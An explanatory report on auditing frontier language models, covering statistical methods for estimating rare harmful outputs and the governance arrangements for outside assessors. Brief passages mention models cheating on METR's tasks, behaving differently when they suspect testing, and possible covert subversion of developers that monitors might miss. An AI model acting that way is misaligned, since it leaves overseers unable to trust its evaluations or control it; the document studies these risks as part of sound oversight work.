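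### The probability of an answer nobody has seen

So far each trial has been a pass or a fail. Auditors of language models can often learn more, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the first token of a dangerous sentence has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the rest of the sentence has a probability of one-half once the model has written that token. The model will write the sentence once in 20,000 attempts, on average. The auditor can calculate this from a single pass of the model over the sentence, even if the model never writes it during the audit.

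Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 queries at random from the expected kind of use.
2. For each query, find its elicitation probability, P, which is the chance that the model responds with the bad behaviour.
3. Convert each P into a score, −ln(−ln P), which spreads out the very small values.
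4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back into probabilities.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln P for the riskiest query by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is one-half:

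| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

This curve implies about six bad answers in a million queries. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have less than a 1% chance of finding one.

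#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using Claude models from 2024. They measured 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates, the more dangerous error, occurred 34% of the time with the new method and 72% with the simpler one.

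The forecast errors varied widely around the average. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (calculated on a logarithmic scale). An auditor wouldn't know which of these two groups their own forecast belonged to.

Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate, typically off by a factor of six. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword instead of calculating the probability of one exact sentence. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would elicit the keyword in more than half of its answers. This method needs only black-box access, but it took at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.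 Many newer models write long reasoning before they answer, so a single pass no longer gives the probability of the final answer, and auditors would often need to sample answers this way instead.

#### Where the line can mislead

The forecast uses a line fitted to ten points, so a different sample of queries could give a different line. That the line is straight is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three shapes for the tail, and Jones and colleagues chose the one consistent with a straight line, partly by analogy with other regularities in language models. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and suggest the method could be extended to billions of queries, but haven't tested it at that scale.

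The most serious weakness is that the riskiest queries may not resemble the rest. If one user in a million types a phrase that switches the model into a different mode, the scores of 1,000 ordinary queries contain no information about that phrase. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers can't assume continuity in software, because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. Many of the forecasts were accurate, which suggests that language models are smoother than conventional programs, at least on these topics, but doesn't rule out an isolated failure.

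*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds on the same idea by calculating the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If F is the share of queries at or below that level, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. When F is 99.9%, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new queries. However, the study's evaluation set contains only about 2,300 queries. If none of them exceeded the level, the estimated F would be 100% and the calculated risk would be zero for any n, unless the auditor extrapolated the tail.

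*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that measured risk scores predict its rare failures more accurately. This could make audits more reliable, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model fail less often.

### Low-probability estimation

An auditor may also want the overall rate of a rare output instead of the risk of the worst query. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this task low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model's output has some property over a given distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton pointed out that with far fewer than 10 billion samples, random sampling will almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

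"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studies a simple case in which a small model always writes its most probable token, and the rare event is that it writes one particular token. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and splits each into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, so a thousand recorded activations yield a million combinations. Some of these may produce the token even if none of the original activations did.

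*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes weaknesses in both methods. The searches often find no input that produces the rarest tokens, so they also return zero. Combining activations avoids this but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent. The earlier evaluation also adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

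Parulekar and Liu replace one very rare event with a series of common ones:

1. Start with a large set of activations and score each by how close the target token is to coming first.
2. Set a threshold that some of them pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors, and vary the copies slightly without letting them fall below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the token comes first.
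5. Multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If half survive each round, 20 rounds correspond to a probability of about one in a million, and 30 rounds to about one in a billion. On models with one, two and four layers, the method estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the combining method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the combining method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that an auditor of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer.

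This is still far from an audit of a frontier model. The varied activations come from an approximate statistical model, so some may not correspond to any text a user could type. A dangerous answer also usually runs to hundreds of tokens and can be worded in many ways.

### Searching for failures

Testers usually search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. They write hostile prompts or have software adjust a prompt until the model fails. One success proves that the failure exists, which 3 million random queries might not do. But it doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure, because the tester chose the prompt to cause it.

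Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A team that found and fixed dozens of these faults would barely have improved the software for ordinary users. Jones and colleagues make the same point about language models, and add that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck.

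As with the adaptive audits described earlier, a search that finds nothing is evidence only against failures that the searcher could have found. A tester can partly measure the searcher's ability by planting known failures in a copy of the model. If the searcher finds all of ten planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the searcher would find at least 74% of similar failures. Real failures may be much harder to find than planted ones.

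#### Combining search with sampling

Importance sampling works much like YouTube's oversampling of risky videos, except that a search can decide where to sample. Each failure in the test counts with a weight:

weight = probability of the query in real use / probability of the query in the test

Suppose one query in 10,000 concerns a topic on which the model fails 1% of the time, and the model never fails on other topics. The true failure rate is one in a million, so a random sample would need about 10 million queries to contain ten failures. An auditor who suspects the topic could draw half of a 2,000-query test from it. That half would contain about ten failures, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in a million, from a sample 5,000 times smaller.

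The same test is much worse at ruling out failures. The other 1,000 queries represent 99.99% of real use, and if none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for that use is 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. Importance sampling can give a good estimate of how often a failure occurs if the auditor knows about it, but it can't justify a low limit on the rate of failures that nobody suspects.

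It also requires the probability of each query in real use. Researchers who generate queries with a language model can calculate this probability, but an auditor studying human users has to estimate it from logs, usually by topic.

Forecasts can also make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the choice made a large difference, they were right 79% of the time.

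### Users who try to cause a failure

An attacker will look for a prompt on which a model fails and then use it repeatedly, so an attacker's queries are not random draws from an operational profile. This makes attacks different from hazards such as weather, which doesn't depend on where an aircraft's software is weak. A prompt that accounts for one query in a billion today could soon account for thousands in a billion if someone posts it online. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's responses.

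This objection is right that no sample of ordinary conversations can show how often a determined attacker will succeed. But an auditor can measure how much effort it takes to cause a failure. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they resist a burglar with specified tools.

A prompt's elicitation probability is one measure of the effort an attack takes. If a prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who keeps repeating it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. How much of an obstacle this is depends on whether the developer notices and blocks the account first.

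For attackers who adapt, the auditor can sample people instead of prompts. If 20 skilled testers each spend 40 hours on a model and none succeeds, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of such testers would succeed in that time. This limit is loose, but it applies to attackers who adapt. As with the scenarios in a test of agents, the auditor learns more about other attackers by adding testers than by giving the same 20 people more attempts.

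The reply also has weaknesses. Nobody can list the world's attackers, and the most capable may not take part in paid tests. A limit based on effort can also become outdated quickly. A better AI assistant may do 40 hours of a tester's work in one hour, and once an attacker publishes a working prompt, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it.

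## Who audits frontier models and what they certify

Good sampling methods are of little use to an auditor who can't see a company's records or publish the results. For frontier models, most of the arrangements governing access and publication are a few months old. They include a voluntary agreement with the White House, contracts between OpenAI and four outside organisations, new laws in three American states and, from January 2027, the EU's platform rules.

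### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it asks of companies:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use.
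2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Large companies organise their financial audits in much the same way. But the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the administration's message to the companies as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

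Under the accord, the external auditor examines the controls. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as intended without estimating how often the model misbehaves, just as a test of invoice approvals doesn't measure how many invoices have the wrong amount.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Their minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027. A company may therefore hire its auditor before writing the standards that the auditor will presumably check.

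The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The gap is real, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

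Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

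| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | What happens inside models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | May sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
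| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

None of these assignments is an audit of OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI presents them as part of its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. Transluce's six weeks end after the 31 December deadline, but that deadline applies only to hiring.

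METR's assignment comes closest to the kind of audit that sampling theory describes. In a reinforcement learning run, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Records of those attempts can serve as a sampling frame, which testers of frontier models usually lack. If METR drew 3,000 attempts at random and found no misbehaviour, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all attempts contained any. In a run of 100 million attempts, up to 100,000 could still contain misbehaviour. The result would apply only to training, not to what customers see. METR may not estimate a rate, since it plans to focus on finding failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

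One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". This wording rules out even a single attempt, so Apollo could disprove the claim with one transcript but couldn't prove it by sampling. An automated monitor could read every session, but the conclusion would then depend on how many attempts the monitor misses. Another of the four claims bears on this, since it concerns whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

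### Who controls publication

OpenAI's partners have somewhat more freedom to publish than before. When METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Under the November terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

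Information from employees is harder to publish. Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal and describe how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce writes its own report, and OpenAI sees it in advance and may request redactions. If they disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results on such models. This is a serious restriction because a company may use its newest models internally for some time before releasing them.

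These terms resemble a limitation of scope in a financial audit, where the auditor reports that some evidence was unavailable. Telling readers that something is missing is better than editing silently, but they still can't judge whether the missing material would have changed their minds.

The access also falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that the access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that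 no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Restrictions on contact with staff matter for sampling, because talking to employees is one of the few independent ways to learn that a set of transcripts is incomplete. Some restriction is still understandable in a company with valuable secrets.

Anthropic has also let outsiders see internal data. NPR mentions a November report by METR on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. OpenAI is evidently not the only company that controls what gets published, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

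### Three state laws

American states have begun to make outside audits compulsory. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes measures that states enacted in 2026:

- Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication.
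- California will convene working groups to write standards for auditors. It is also creating a register, and nobody outside it may offer or conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, so lawmakers there could consider a bill in early 2027.

Illinois therefore requires developers to be audited, while California and Virginia are working out who may conduct audits. According to the Coalition, auditors would verify that a developer follows its safety protocols and the law. A developer could pass such an audit even if its model fails often, as long as its protocols permit that.

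### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The group includes staff from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor may assert | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mostly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
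| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Conclusions about all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check for deception by the company | That no deception large enough to matter took place | Not yet feasible |

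Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from tests of one component, since a model can cause harm without reaching the public.

Their overview of the levels specifies no sample size, error rate or population. One AAL-2 audit could rest on 59 conversations and another on 59,000. The omission is partly reasonable because the levels describe how much the auditor had to trust the company, which no sample size can express. Withheld transcripts would undermine a sampling limit just as the subsidiary's missing invoices did. At AAL-1 the auditor largely has to take the company's word that nothing is missing, while at AAL-4 it could rule out significant deliberate withholding.

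An assurance level doesn't show whether the auditor examined enough transcripts. However honest the company was, an AAL-4 audit that found no failures in 59 conversations would show only that fewer than 5% of conversations fail. Auditors could easily publish both the level and the sampling figures.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

Europe's platform audits will soon cover a frontier AI product. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026) notes in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that this is a first for an AI chatbot. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* reports that OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold.

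Search Engine Journal reports that the decision designates ChatGPT itself. The decision still covers a service rather than a model, so it apparently excludes products that other companies build on the same model. OpenAI's new duties include assessing and reducing the systemic risks of the service and its algorithms. A favourable opinion would mean that OpenAI had met those duties for ChatGPT, not that GPT-6.2 is safe.

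The duties apply by January 2027, and the first audited period should start then too. If that period lasted about ten months, like the one for X's second audit, it would run to the end of October 2027.

#### A representative sample of conversations

The sampling rule, written for platforms, requires a representative sample but doesn't define the items. For a chatbot, an item could be one answer or a whole conversation, and the choice can determine the audit's result. Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations, 980 with five answers each and 20 with 200 answers each. Ten of the long conversations contain three harmful answers each.

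| What the auditor draws | What the auditor reads | Share with a failure | Chance that 59 draws contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | That answer only | 0.3% | 82% |
| Conversations | The whole conversation | 1% | 55% |
| Answers | The whole conversation around it | 22% | Less than one in a million |

The last method works like monetary unit sampling but samples answers instead of dollars, so long conversations are more likely to be selected. It is the best of the three for finding this problem. The auditor would have to correct for conversation length to estimate the share of conversations that go wrong.

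As with feeds, auditors need larger samples when the service changes or when they report separately on groups such as minors. OpenAI's replay study covered four model releases in about seven months, so a year might include six versions. Separate conclusions for each version, for minors and adults, and for answers with and without a web search would require 24 groups. The auditor would need 59 conversations without a failure in each group, or 1,416 in total, to show that every group's failure rate is below 5%.

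A 5% limit is far too lax for serious harm. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations per group, or 720,000 in total. OpenAI has the logs for this, but people couldn't read that many conversations, so the auditor would need an automated grader and a way to check it for mistakes.

### Platform audits and model audits compared

OpenAI will soon be subject to both kinds of audit, which differ considerably.

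| | Platform audits under the DSA | OpenAI's embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The law sets the duties, and the platform supplies the benchmarks | OpenAI published its priorities and agrees a scope with each assessor |
| Who pays | The platform | Transluce accepts no payment; OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| Access | The law requires the platform to cooperate and provide relevant data | By agreement; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
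| After a bad finding | The platform must respond publicly, and the Commission can investigate and fine it | OpenAI's management and board decide what to do |

In both cases, the audited company has a lot of influence over the criteria. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document in which OpenAI names four areas to assess and seven principles for the work. Assessors would check specific safety claims. Each claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. Such a claim would at least come close to defining a population, which is more than many DSA audit reports do. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors themselves to define the metrics and criteria.

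Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still has some reason to be gentle because it hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027 and OpenAI controls the invitation. It has, however, promised to report publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, which may well be useful to OpenAI but isn't an audit.

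Platform auditors have legal backing when they request data, but this doesn't guarantee good audits, as the one-page sampling appendix for X shows. Platforms can also change auditors after an unwelcome result. To prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an official body, modelled on the PCAOB, to supervise auditors.

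### What companies do with bad news

An audit protects people only if somebody acts on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* searched 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. It classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

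This test counts a company as not having responded if it quietly fixed a problem or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of ignored findings is probably below 86%. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 of the 179 findings, or 43%, would remain unfixed, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones.

The study found some government policy response to 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. Most of these reports didn't come from auditors that companies had hired under an accord or a law, so the figures don't predict how the new arrangements will work, but they suggest that publishing a finding is often not enough to produce a visible response.

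Evaluators also have to decide when to publish the flaws they find. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce gives developers advance notice of serious flaws when this is likely to reduce harm, but remains free to publish. Advance notice makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It still leaves the repair to the developer, whereas a platform that rejects its DSA auditor's recommendation must at least explain why.

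### Is it too early for an audit opinion?

Brundage and colleagues, Desai and the Transparency Coalition want model audits to resemble financial audits. Their strongest argument is that most people who rely on a model will never be able to judge the tests themselves. A bank choosing an AI supplier needs a conclusion from someone who has seen confidential evidence and would suffer for being wrong. The Coalition's example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Accountants are already moving in this direction. Desai describes a joint offering by the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

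The case for waiting is that an audit opinion needs agreed criteria and reliable measurements, and model evaluation has few of either. In METR's June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If experienced evaluators can't settle on a number, an auditor's signature won't make it more reliable but may reassure readers who never look at the limitations.

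Both sides can be right, because they are mostly discussing different claims. An auditor can already form an opinion on whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept its monitoring on and told its board about the failures. These controls leave records that an auditor can sample, much as invoice approvals do. An opinion that a model will rarely cause serious harm when used next year would need evidence that nobody can yet collect.

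Accountants also have a more modest format than an audit, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they report what they checked and what they found without giving an overall opinion. Readers have to draw their own conclusions. OpenAI's embedded assessments already resemble this format, and its name would suit them better than "audit". Illinois law will still require the developers it covers to have an independent audit every year, even though the science is not yet mature.
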